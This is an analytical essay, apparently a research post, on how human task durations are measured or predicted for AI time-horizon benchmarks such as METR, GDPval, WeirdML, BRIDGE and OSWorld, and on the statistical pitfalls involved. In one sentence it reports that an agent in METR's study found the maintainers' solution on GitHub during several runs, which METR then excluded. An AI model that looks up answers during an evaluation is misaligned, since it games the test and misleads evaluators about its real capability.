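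*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports new times for the same 220 tasks from experts working without AI. The median was 2.34 hours, less than half of GDPval's median of five hours. The new times cover setting up the task, reading the source files, doing the work and checking it. They are described as recorded times, but as estimates in an appendix, so they may not be more accurate than GDPval's.

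Part of the difference may come from what counts as the task. GDPval's instructions supply the full context, while in an ordinary job people often have to find out what a client wants and where the data is. A professional remembering the original job may have counted the time spent on this, which an expert with the instructions could skip. If so, the shorter times are the better match for AI systems, which receive the same instructions.

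The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses 240 completed freelance projects, with hours reported by the professionals who did them. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. They cost $633 on average, or about $22 per hour, which is less than a sixth of the rate at which Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time. Freelance rates depend on where people live as well as on their skill, but the gap is a reason to doubt that "a professional's hour" means the same in both studies.

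| Tasks | Source of the hours | Mean (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 18 issues | Maintainers' times from a trial | 1.3 | – |
| GDPval, all 1,320 tasks | Professionals' reports, checked by others | 8.63 | 4 |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | Professionals' reports, checked by others | 9.49 | 5 |
| The same 220 tasks, Zeinali and colleagues | New times from experts without AI | – | 2.34 |
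| Remote Labor Index, 240 projects | Freelancers' reports | 28.9 | 11.5 |

The means are about twice the medians or more, because a few projects are extremely long. One GDPval task has a reported time of 605 hours. Most tasks in a benchmark with "an average of 29 hours" may therefore be much shorter than that.

### Squashed commits, parallel work and coding agents

Many projects squash commits, which means combining all the commits on a branch into one when merging it. If the developer in the invented example squashed the six commits, the project's main history would show only one. Adding up gaps or measuring the span would then give zero hours, and counting active days would give one day instead of two. OpenAI squashes commits in the Codex repository, so Epoch had to retrieve the original branch commits from GitHub, which researchers who have only the main history can't do.

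Parallel work leads to double counting. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* shows a developer with several changes in progress over the same few days. If two changes each span the same nine days, adding their spans gives 18 days of work by one person. Adding up gaps causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If a developer alternates between two changes during an afternoon, the whole afternoon may count toward both.

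Coding agents make both problems worse because a developer can run several at once. They also make commits less reliable evidence of when a person was working. The agents that helped build the Atari simulation ran around the clock, so its 137 hours aren't hours of human labor. The total could include nights when the developers were asleep, and it leaves out any time people spent planning between sessions.

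Even careful timing measures something different when people use AI. Zeinali and colleagues found that experts with AI spent about 23% less time on GDPval tasks, counting the time they spent waiting for its output. The human durations behind a time horizon should normally come from people working without AI, but a commit history often doesn't show whether the developer used it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies measure task completion time in such different ways that readers can usually compare only whether it rose or fell, not by how much.

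Benchmark makers could avoid AI-assisted work by using changes from before coding assistants became common. But AI models are more likely to have seen older changes in training, and agents with internet access can look them up. In METR's study of 18 issues, the agent found the maintainers' solution on GitHub in several runs, and METR excluded those runs.

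## Durations predicted by language models and statistical models

When nobody timed the work and no usable record of it exists, researchers can predict how long a person would take. Some ask a language model, as Epoch AI did for the pull requests in the Codex repository. Others infer a task's difficulty from which AI systems can do it, then convert the difficulty into minutes. Either method requires little beyond computing time, so researchers can make thousands of predictions.

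### Asking a language model

In February 2026, METR published a study of 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To find out how much time the staff had saved, METR needed to know how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarized what the agent did in each transcript, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would need to produce the same successful output.

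That imagined worker resembles METR's maintainers more than its contractors. The prompt also required GPT-5 to assign no time to failed requests or plans the user abandoned. An engineer working alone would run into some dead ends too, and the prompt has no instruction on whether to allow for them.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated 8 more from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. On average, GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones, with occasional larger misses. The logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. GPT-5's estimates were usually higher, which METR suggests is because its staff specialize in the work they do and are faster at it than a generic experienced engineer. GPT-5 also tended to assume a task had succeeded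 if the user left without complaining.

None of the 34 human figures was a measured time, so the comparison shows only that GPT-5's estimates are similar to the staff's. Alexander Barry, who has analyzed time-horizon data for METR, recalls hearing that only about 60% of METR's estimates for some tasks fell within a factor of 3 of the baseliners' times. If people's estimates are that inaccurate, GPT-5's could agree well with them and still be far from the time a person would take.

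### A test against tracked hours

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes a harder test that uses 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a project management program. Developers had recorded both a time estimate and the hours they spent on each task.

| Who estimated | Correlation of rankings | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who knew the codebase | 0.50 | 0.67 |
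| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the title and description | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, also given ten examples with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks by duration almost as well as the developers did, but it was much worse at predicting how far apart the durations were. A straight-line fit to the logarithms explains about 45% of the variation for the developers and 21% for Claude (the squared correlations).

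METR compares its 0.83 with these figures, but GPT-5's task was easier because METR gave it the finished code and checked its predictions against other estimates instead of tracked hours.

Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Anyone guessing from a title and a short description would tend to do the same, because with so little information a guess near the average is safest. But this bias distorts trends. If a model estimates 30 minutes for tasks that take 15 minutes, and 4 hours for tasks that take 8 hours, its estimates span three doublings while the true durations span five. A horizon that really doubles every 6 months would then appear to double every 10 months.

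Anthropic also tried different descriptions of the imagined worker, such as an "employee with appropriate skills". The estimates hardly changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions of the prompt. This suggests that small changes in wording matter little, but the descriptions all refer to much the same person, so they don't test whether Claude can distinguish how long a task would take a maintainer from how long it would take a newcomer.

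In a later report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic used Claude's estimates of human time to calculate horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from real conversations. The model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when businesses and developers used it through Anthropic's programming interface, and on tasks of about 19 hours in the Claude.ai chat application. The corresponding figure on METR's benchmark is 2 hours. Anthropic notes that users choose tasks they expect to work, and that they can split up a long task and correct Claude along the way. Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, so errors in its judgment could affect both the durations and the success rates.

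### WeirdML's imagined researcher

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, such as recognizing a star or a triangle among scattered points. Its maker couldn't afford to pay people to solve them, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses estimates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. The models estimated how long the median AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on every problem. They were told to assume that the researcher works alone and can search the internet but has no AI help.

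The four models' predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The analysis uses each prediction as a separate duration for the same task instead of averaging them. This spreads the results along the time axis, which probably makes the fitted slope unreliable but should have little effect on the 50% horizon.

The horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and doubled every 4.8 months. METR found a doubling time of about 7 months over its whole period and about 4 months for models released since spring 2024. The growth rates are therefore similar, but the horizons differ greatly in length from METR's.

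| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on WeirdML | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 1.1 hours | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 1.9 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 14.5 hours | 6 |

Because the ratio is roughly constant, the trends can agree even though the levels differ. The ratio for Claude 3 Opus is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its WeirdML horizon runs from 16 minutes to 2.3 hours.

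WeirdML's maker warns against reading much into the levels, mainly because nobody has timed a person on any of the problems. Before seeing the AI estimates, the maker had estimated times for three of the problems. The maker's estimates were about a third of the AI figures for a score of 25% and an eighth for a score of 95%. The WeirdML and METR figures are also for different kinds of people, since METR times experienced professionals and let some of them use AI on RE-Bench.

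Rescaling all the AI estimates to match the maker's own guesses for three problems brings the horizons close to METR's, which the maker thinks is probably a coincidence. It also lengthens the doubling time by almost a fifth, from 4.8 to 5.7 months, because it shortens the durations for high scores more than those for low ones.

The rescaling also widens a gap between GPT-5's horizons at different score thresholds. Its horizon is shorter when a run must score 90% or 95% than when it needs only 25% or 50%, although the horizons should be the same if human time measures difficulty consistently. The maker suspects that some of the gap is real. One problem may need a clever idea and very little code, while another needs a lot of routine code, and AI has a much bigger advantage on the second even if both would take a person the same time.

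The prompts may also have mixed up human and AI difficulty. They used code written by AI models to show what different scores required, and they noted which score ranges had no examples. Without an example above 90%, a model could reasonably treat such a score as very hard to reach and predict that a person would need weeks to achieve it.

### How BRIDGE turns AI results into minutes

*BRIDGE*, which Fengyuan Liu, Jay Gala and colleagues presented in February 2026, uses AI results openly and doesn't need a description of the task at all. It relies on a version of item response theory with one number for each AI system and two for each task:

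probability of success = logistic(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of success. The task's discrimination, a, measures how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones. METR's tasks have a discrimination of 3.92, so a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds about 98% of the time. At GDPval's discrimination of 1.10, a system with the same advantage succeeds 75% of the time.

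A statistical program finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain a large table of passes and failures. It uses no human times, so the resulting difficulties are on an arbitrary scale. To convert them to durations, Liu and colleagues take the 170 tasks from METR's original suite, whose human durations are known, and fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the duration by 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 took 10 minutes, one of difficulty 1 would take about 23 minutes and one of difficulty 3 almost two hours.

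The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithms (an R² of 0.81). The relationship is strong, but the wide range of durations makes large errors look small, as it does for the agreement between HST-Bench's annotators. If METR's tasks were spread evenly from one second to 30 hours on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.81 would still leave a typical error of about a factor of four.

### Predictions for other benchmarks

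Liu and colleagues used the line to predict durations for four benchmarks whose human times they had not used to fit it. One of these, MLE-bench, consists of machine learning contests from the website Kaggle. They used 38 of its contests and set three standards for each: a valid entry, a score above the median, and a medal.

| Benchmark | BRIDGE's predictions | Human times for comparison |
|---|---|---|
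| SWE-bench Verified | Centered on 4 to 15 minutes | Annotators put 52% of tasks between 15 minutes and 1 hour |
| Cybench | 92.3% within a factor of two of the first solve time | First solve times |
| GDPval | Centered on 4 to 15 minutes | Median of 5 hours in GDPval, 2.34 hours in Zeinali and colleagues' times |
| MLE-bench, winning a medal | Mostly 4 to 64 hours | – |

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predictions rise with each difficulty bucket and match the buckets better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 do. But METR's contractors mostly took longer than 15 minutes even on tasks from the lowest bucket, so the predictions are probably too short for newcomers. BRIDGE also predicts a short human time when AI models have memorized a task's fix, because their success makes the task look easy.

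The Cybench result is less impressive than it looks because of the problems it covers. Liu and colleagues left out every problem that no model solved, because a task that everybody fails gives no reliable estimate of its difficulty. On the problems they kept, the predictions had an R² of 0.45 with the first solve times. If the errors are log-normal and the R² was calculated on logarithms, the Cybench result and the R² together imply that the solve times of these problems don't vary much, and that guessing the same typical time for every problem would put about 81% of them within a factor of two.

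BRIDGE's close match to the fastest teams is also odd, because Liu and colleagues fitted the line to the average times of METR's baseliners. If its predictions are right for the fastest team, they are probably too low for an ordinary professional. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ranked the problems correctly but gave times well above the first solve times. Those higher times may be reasonable, because the prompt asked about an experienced competitor working alone, who would normally be slower than the fastest team.

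BRIDGE's predictions fail most clearly on GDPval. They are far below the times that Patwardhan and colleagues collected. Zeinali and colleagues' median is shorter, but it is still 9 to 35 times as long as the predictions, which center on 4 to 15 minutes.

A lenient grading standard may explain part of the gap, because predicted durations are shorter when work passes more easily. Gemini 3 Pro graded the work without seeing an expert's version, and its instructions allowed it to pass work that only came close to meeting the requirements.

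The evidence connecting GDPval to METR's tasks is also limited and indirect. Of the AI systems that Liu and colleagues list under METR's tasks, six also appear under SWE-bench Verified, one under Cybench, and none under GDPval or MLE-bench. The GDPval durations therefore depend on other systems whose ability BRIDGE estimates from SWE-bench Verified or Cybench. If those systems are better at writing reports than at repairing code, BRIDGE will underestimate how long the reports take.

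### Is the argument circular?

One reason to measure human time is to find out whether AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Durations predicted from AI failures can't answer that question. In METR's internal repository, for example, AI systems always failed at adding comments to ten files, a quick job for a maintainer. If the task's human time is measured, these failures are evidence that human time is a poor guide to AI difficulty. BRIDGE would hide that evidence, because it would predict a long duration for the task from the failures.

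One unit of difficulty is about 1.2 doublings of human time, so a discrimination of 3.92 means that the log-odds of success fall by about 3.3 per doubling. With METR's measured and estimated durations, they fall by about 0.6. The slope is steeper partly because Liu and colleagues reduce repeated runs to a single pass or fail. But a curve also always looks steeper when tasks are placed along it using the same results it is supposed to explain.

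BRIDGE's time horizons double about every six months and reach roughly two hours for the best model. Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it independent validation of METR's findings, because the conversion to minutes comes from METR's data and the paper's theoretical argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

The best defense is that the line relating difficulty to duration isn't circular. On METR's tasks, most of the durations came from people and the difficulties came from AI systems, so the two might not have matched. The growth in ability is also estimated largely from results on other benchmarks, and it could have been much faster or slower than METR's trend.

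Liu and colleagues' data contain no results for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, but they rank it as the best model, which implies a horizon of about two hours. METR measured 4.5 to 4.8 hours. The prediction has the right order of magnitude but is too low by more than a factor of two, which is equivalent to over six months of progress at the rate BRIDGE estimates.

This defense supports the rise in ability better than it supports the doubling time. Each unit of ability multiplies human time by 2.26, so a doubling every six months means ability grows by about 0.85 units in that time. If each unit multiplied human time by 4 in some other field, the same AI results would mean a doubling every three and a half months. AI results alone aren't enough to determine which figure is right. The conversion may not be constant even within METR's suite, where Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly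 rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30.

### Timings that would settle it

To check the conversion, researchers would have to time people on tasks from the new benchmarks. They should choose the tasks without regard to whether any AI system has solved them, and publish BRIDGE's predictions before the timing starts. The people should be similar to METR's baseliners and work under the same rules. Otherwise, the measured times could differ from the predictions because the people or the rules were different.

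Timing a handful of GDPval tasks would probably be enough to detect an error of a factor of ten or more. Checking whether a unit of difficulty corresponds to the same amount of human time would take more work. If researchers timed 40 tasks with predicted durations spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 minutes to 8 hours, and BRIDGE's typical error was a factor of four, they could determine the conversion rate to within about a third in either direction.

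Three successful attempts at each task would take about 200 hours if the predictions were right on average. At Kwa and colleagues' rate of $143.61 an hour, they would cost almost $29,000, not counting failed attempts. That is modest compared with the cost of timing whole benchmarks, and the results would apply to all other tasks of the same kind.

### When a prediction is good enough

Predictions are good at ordering tasks that differ greatly in length. With a typical error of a factor of four on each prediction, BRIDGE would correctly order a 10-minute task and a 10-hour task about 98% of the time, but a 30-minute task and a one-hour task only about 63% of the time. Anthropic likewise recommends using Claude's estimates to compare tasks and track changes over time.

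Predicted durations can also fill in scattered missing times in a suite where most times come from people, because random errors largely cancel in the fitted horizon. A language model's estimate is the safer choice for this purpose, provided the model hasn't seen how AI systems performed on the task. Researchers can also tell the model which kind of worker to imagine and check its estimates against the measured tasks in the same suite.

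The most important gaps are the 26 tasks of eight hours or more for which METR (2026) has no measured times. If one method supplied all of these durations, any bias in it would affect nearly all the tasks that determine the horizons of the newest models. In Anthropic's test, language models tended to underestimate long tasks. BRIDGE has few measured times of that length to calibrate against, and it can't estimate a task's duration until some AI system solves the task.

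## Time horizons computed across nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR applied one formula to durations from most of these sources. The study, by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, relied almost entirely on published scores. It used nine benchmarks for which METR could estimate human times and find results for many leading AI systems. METR compared these benchmarks with its own software tasks and with data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

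| Source of tasks | What serves as the human duration | Share of tasks that people attempted |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Timed attempts, with some estimates | Most |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' difficulty buckets | None |
| GPQA Diamond | Mean of two experts' reported times | All |
| MATH | One person's practice times | Some |
| AIME (mock exams) | Share of the time limit, lengthened by assumed success rates | None |
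| LiveCodeBench | Rule of thumb for three levels of difficulty | None |
| OSWorld | Students' times on first attempts | All |
| WebArena | Records of attempts | Some |
| Video-MME | Length of the video | None |
| RLBench | Length of the supplied demonstrations | None |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Distance divided by an assumed speed | None |

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues criticize the study for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and on strong assumptions about how tasks are structured. This criticism is fair for AIME and LiveCodeBench, where the durations come largely from one person's judgment, but less so for OSWorld and GPQA Diamond, where people attempted every task.

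### Fitting a curve to published scores

METR's usual method needs the result of every AI run on every task, but many leaderboards publish only one percentage per system. METR therefore used two methods, depending on how much detail was available. It also added a term for lucky guesses:

probability of success = c + (1 − c) × logistic(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer. It is zero for most free-response tasks, 1/n for a question with n choices, and 1/1000 for AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On questions with four choices, c is 25%, so a system is at its "50%" horizon when it gets 62.5% of the answers right.

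Where scores are available for single tasks or groups of tasks, METR uses maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the horizon and slope that make the observed scores most probable. Suppose every easy LiveCodeBench problem takes a person 8 minutes and every hard one takes 40, and a system solves 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. The horizon is then 40 minutes. The log-odds of success fall from 2.2 to 0 over 2.3 doublings of human time, so the slope is about 0.95. The score on medium problems adds a third point, and the fitted curve is a compromise between all three.

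METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the systems on it have a slope below 0.25, because it considers human time too weakly related to success in those cases. It excluded Video-MME for this reason.

An overall score isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. When METR has only that score, it assumes a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and finds the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the actual score. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person time t, and an AI system scores 80%. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

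- With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings above t, or about 5t.
- With a slope of 1.2, it is only 1.16 doublings above t, or about 2.2t.

The assumed slope doesn't affect the horizon at a score of 50%, but it matters more the further the score is from 50%. A system that scores 20% has a horizon of t/5 with the first slope and t/2.2 with the second. If the best score rises from 20% to 80% in two years, the horizon grows 25-fold with the first slope, doubling every 5.2 months, and 5-fold with the second, doubling every 10.4 months.

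METR still wants, among other data, results for individual tasks on MATH, RLBench and the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. The horizons for these four benchmarks presumably depend on the assumed slope.

To find a trend, METR fits a line made of straight segments to only the systems whose horizon exceeded all earlier ones. It calculates the doubling time over the period when this line was within the range of the benchmark's task lengths. This keeps the most extreme extrapolations out of the growth rates, though METR says that many of the horizons are longer than the benchmark's longest tasks.

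### Testing the assumed slope

METR tested the second method on benchmarks for which it had more detailed results. On its own tasks, the horizons calculated from overall scores were always within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%. But the slope of 0.6 came from these same tasks, so the test shows only that the calculation works when the slope is right, and 0.6 may not be right for other benchmarks.

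LiveCodeBench is a harder test of the approximate method because its real slope is much steeper than 0.6. As expected from the example above, the method made progress look too fast. It converted the high overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon than the detailed results supported.

For GPQA, METR compared the detailed results with overall scores from other sources. It says the approximate trend was steeper here too, yet it calls the two cases opposites. The best systems have slopes below 0.6 on GPQA Diamond, so according to the formula, assuming a slope of 0.6 should make their horizons too short and the trend too shallow. METR's description is therefore probably a slip.

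The approximate trend for AIME was also steeper than the detailed one. METR thinks this is probably because the overall scores didn't include models from early 2024. Leaving out an early leading model makes the starting point too low, and using a better slope wouldn't correct that.

### Levels and growth rates in 2025

For software, mathematics and science questions, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes, doubling about every four months. METR concluded that its earlier result for software was probably not an outlier.

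Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for the other group but grew at a similar rate. METR describes computer use as about two years behind. A 50-fold increase takes 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR had no set of driving tasks, so it used reports of how far cars drove between disengagements, when the software stops driving and a person takes over. The reports came from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR gave equal weight to city and highway miles and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour, respectively.

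Suppose a version of the software drives 100 miles between disengagements on average. If half of those miles are in a city and take 100 minutes, and the other half are on a highway and take 50 minutes, the average time between disengagements is 150 minutes. If disengagements are equally likely at any moment, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/150). That chance falls to 50% at t = 150 × ln 2, so the horizon is about 104 minutes.

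Differences in human skill don't affect these durations, but METR notes that the horizon would be too long if people use the software only in conditions they know it can handle. If drivers later come to trust it on harder roads, the distance between disengagements will grow more slowly than the software improves. The 20-month figure covers only Tesla's software because Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead, doesn't publish the data needed to calculate a horizon.

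METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. From this it inferred that horizons could reach days or weeks within five years even in domains where they were still seconds or minutes.

### Estimates from 2026

Later studies have mostly covered one domain each. For mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by programming. The site records how long after a problem's publication each registered user first submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human duration. In results up to April 2026, the strongest systems had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the longest horizon had doubled about every 75 days.

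Holmes and Schmitt chose the fastest people because those who finished later may not have started when the problem appeared. They say the durations are probably shorter than a broader group of strong solvers would need. If solvers all started at publication and their times varied by a factor of 2.3, the usual spread among METR's baseliners, the five fastest of 100 would take about a fifth of the typical time, and the five fastest of 1,000 about a tenth. A horizon of 2.5 hours would then correspond to roughly 13 hours of a typical solver's time with 100 solvers, or 27 hours with 1,000.

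AISI estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months at an 80% success rate. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data, using the same success rate and a similar period. AISI's cybersecurity estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That estimate predates the releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both exceeded the trend.

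Computer use still looks much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, which are far longer than those in the original OSWorld. Two annotators each chose a time range for every task, and *OSWorld 2.0* took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. The table shows how many tasks GPT-5.5 completed at its highest reasoning setting.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
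| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% |

On *OSWorld 2.0*, the model's success rate is below 50% even in the shortest group of tasks, so any 50% horizon would be an extrapolation. If tasks in that group typically take 25 minutes, the assumed slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 7 minutes. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the same model succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take eight hours or more. Scoring explains part of the difference, since *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as complete only if the result passes every check. But the model clearly doesn't have one time horizon for both kinds of work.

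The broadest study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of tasks from the US Labor Department's list of occupations. People experienced in the work reported how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the model's answer without changes. In the second quarter of 2024, leading models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, this had risen to just over 70%.

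Mertens and colleagues calculate that task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. However, success in their data falls very little as tasks get longer, with a slope of about 0.08 per doubling, far below the 0.25 that METR requires. With a curve this flat, a gain of ten percentage points moves the horizon by more than five doublings. If the slope were 0.6, the same gain over the same 15 months would mean a doubling time of about 20 months, as slow as Tesla's. Mertens and colleagues note that the doubling time depends on the slope, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

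The horizons are just as unstable. Clark quotes an earlier version of the study, with fewer tasks and evaluations, in which leading models in the second quarter of 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 3 to 4 hours. In the later version, the success rate for the same quarter is 60% on tasks of an hour and a half. Combined with that version's slope, this implies a 50% horizon of about 48 hours, more than ten times as long, although both versions describe similar models.

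### Could the durations explain the gaps?

Nearly every domain in METR's 2025 study has its own source of human times, so a difference in time horizons between two domains could come from the AI systems or from how the human times were obtained. Peters had the same problem in cybersecurity, where all of his data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests. Known errors in the separate benchmarks' human times roughly indicate how much those times could contribute to such a difference.

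| Durations | Possible problem | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | They ignore failed attempts | Horizons 1.3 to 1.5 times as long with a success correction |
| SWE-bench Verified | Estimates for the easiest tasks are too short for newcomers | Up to 8 times as long |
| AIME | The success correction may be too large | Hardest question a tenth as long without it |
| MATH | The times come from one person | About half or double |
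| LiveCodeBench | No success correction | Hard problems twice as long if half of attempts fail |
| OSWorld | One success correction for all tasks | Durations 28% shorter without it |
| WebArena | A few long tasks raise the average | Typical task as little as a third as long |
| Tesla | Assumed speeds | A third longer if city driving averages 20 miles per hour |

Random errors in single tasks mostly cancel out, which helps GPQA Diamond, where each duration comes from only two experts. The problems in the table are more serious because they affect many tasks in the same direction.

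To close a 50-fold gap between software and computer use, the durations for computer use would have to be much longer, or those for software much shorter. Correcting most of the likely errors would instead widen the gap. METR applied its success correction to OSWorld, MATH and AIME but not to its own tasks, which makes the gap look smaller than a consistent rule would. A 50-fold gap would become 69-fold without the correction on OSWorld, or between 64-fold and 74-fold with a correction on METR's tasks as well as OSWorld.

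The assumed slope can't explain the gap either. In a 2025 commentary on METR's first results, Epoch AI put the best OSWorld score at 42.5%. The students' median time was 112 seconds, or about 2.6 minutes after METR's correction. If every task took that long, the horizon would be 1.8 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 2.2 minutes with a slope of 1.2. The difference is small because the score is close to 50%.

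Changing who is timed could have a larger effect. METR's repository maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors on a few small issues. If this were true of METR's whole task suite, using maintainers' times would reduce a 50-fold gap to between 3-fold and 10-fold. But OSWorld's students were also new to the software, and daily users would be faster too. A fair comparison would need experienced people for both benchmarks, and nobody has measured how much that would change the gap.

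There is also direct evidence that AI systems had trouble operating the computer. METR cites an analysis of 550 failed OSWorld attempts, more than 75% of which involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The system had often planned the right steps but couldn't click in the right place. Clicking errors can't fully explain the short horizons, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where systems can read a page's underlying structure instead of an image of it. But people click accurately without thinking about it, so a task can be very short for a person and hard for an AI system even if its human duration is accurate.

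The gap between mathematics contests and computer use is less certain. Suppose a system has a horizon of 90 minutes on AIME and 2 minutes on OSWorld, a 45-fold difference. Without the success correction, the AIME horizon falls to about 19 minutes and the OSWorld horizon to about 1.4 minutes, a 13-fold difference. Computer use still has the shorter horizon, but removing the correction cuts the ratio by more than two thirds.

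Differences within the main group of domains are too small to interpret. Horizons of 50 and 200 minutes differ by a factor of four, but timing a different person on MATH could change its horizon by a factor of two, and using the exam's time limit without the correction could change the AIME horizon by more. The 2025 results therefore don't show whether AI systems were better at mathematics, science questions or software, relative to people.

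The tasks people bring and the help they give the model can change the time horizon by a similar amount, even when the durations come from the same source. Anthropic's two horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both use Claude's own estimates of human time, yet they differ by more than a factor of five.

Growth rates are more robust to errors that make all durations too long or too short by the same factor, but many of the errors affect some durations more than others. The AIME correction, which lengthens the time estimates for hard questions most, can shorten a doubling time from nine months to three and a half. That difference is larger than the whole range of doubling times METR reports for software, mathematics and science. The study is therefore good evidence that horizons in these domains were doubling within months rather than years, but not that they were growing faster in one domain than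 in another.

Tesla's slower growth is harder to attribute to errors in the durations. Over three years, a doubling time of 20 months gives 3.5-fold growth, while one of six months gives 64-fold growth. To hide the faster trend, the error in the durations would have to grow by a factor of 18 over that time. A wrong assumption about driving speed wouldn't do this, because it would affect every version of the software equally. A change in where people use the software could hide some of the growth, but probably not that much.

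### Missing scores and missing domains

METR asks readers to treat the result for any one benchmark as fairly noisy, partly because of limitations in the AI scores. Some leaderboards lack the best models. For example, the earliest LiveCodeBench result is from Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. Many leaderboards also mix different scaffolds. On its own tasks, METR gave models enough computing time for their performance to level off, but it couldn't do this for scores published by others.

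The choice of domains may also make progress look faster. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, so developers can more easily train AI systems on similar tasks. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and suspects that people tend to build them in domains where they expect progress soon. Epoch AI uses chess to show how much the choice of domain matters. Under one speculative conversion of chess ratings into human thinking time, computers of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days.

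METR's domains leave out most of the skills used in management and nursing, which it calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also had very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether horizons in those domains would catch up or stagnate. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

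## Whether a minute of human time means the same difficulty everywhere

Even if human task times were measured perfectly, interpreting an AI system's time horizon would still require two assumptions about difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness means that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Comparability means that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

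Human time can predict failure well over a wide range of task lengths even if an extra minute doesn't add the same difficulty throughout that range. For example, the success rate might fall steeply as tasks approach two minutes of human time, hardly change over the next half hour, and then fall steeply again.

Predictiveness and comparability come last on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for any scale of this kind:

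1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people care about?
2. Do one number for a task's difficulty and one for an AI system's capability describe the results well?
3. Does the annotation have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks, and is it measured well?
4. Does the annotation predict how difficult a task is for AI?
5. Is the relationship between annotation and difficulty the same at every duration?

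Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes, and test the other two on METR's data.

### How steeply success falls

The slope is the simplest measure of predictiveness, and it averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. METR graphs the slopes for other benchmarks, and its remarks about LiveCodeBench and Video-MME are detailed enough for a rough calculation.

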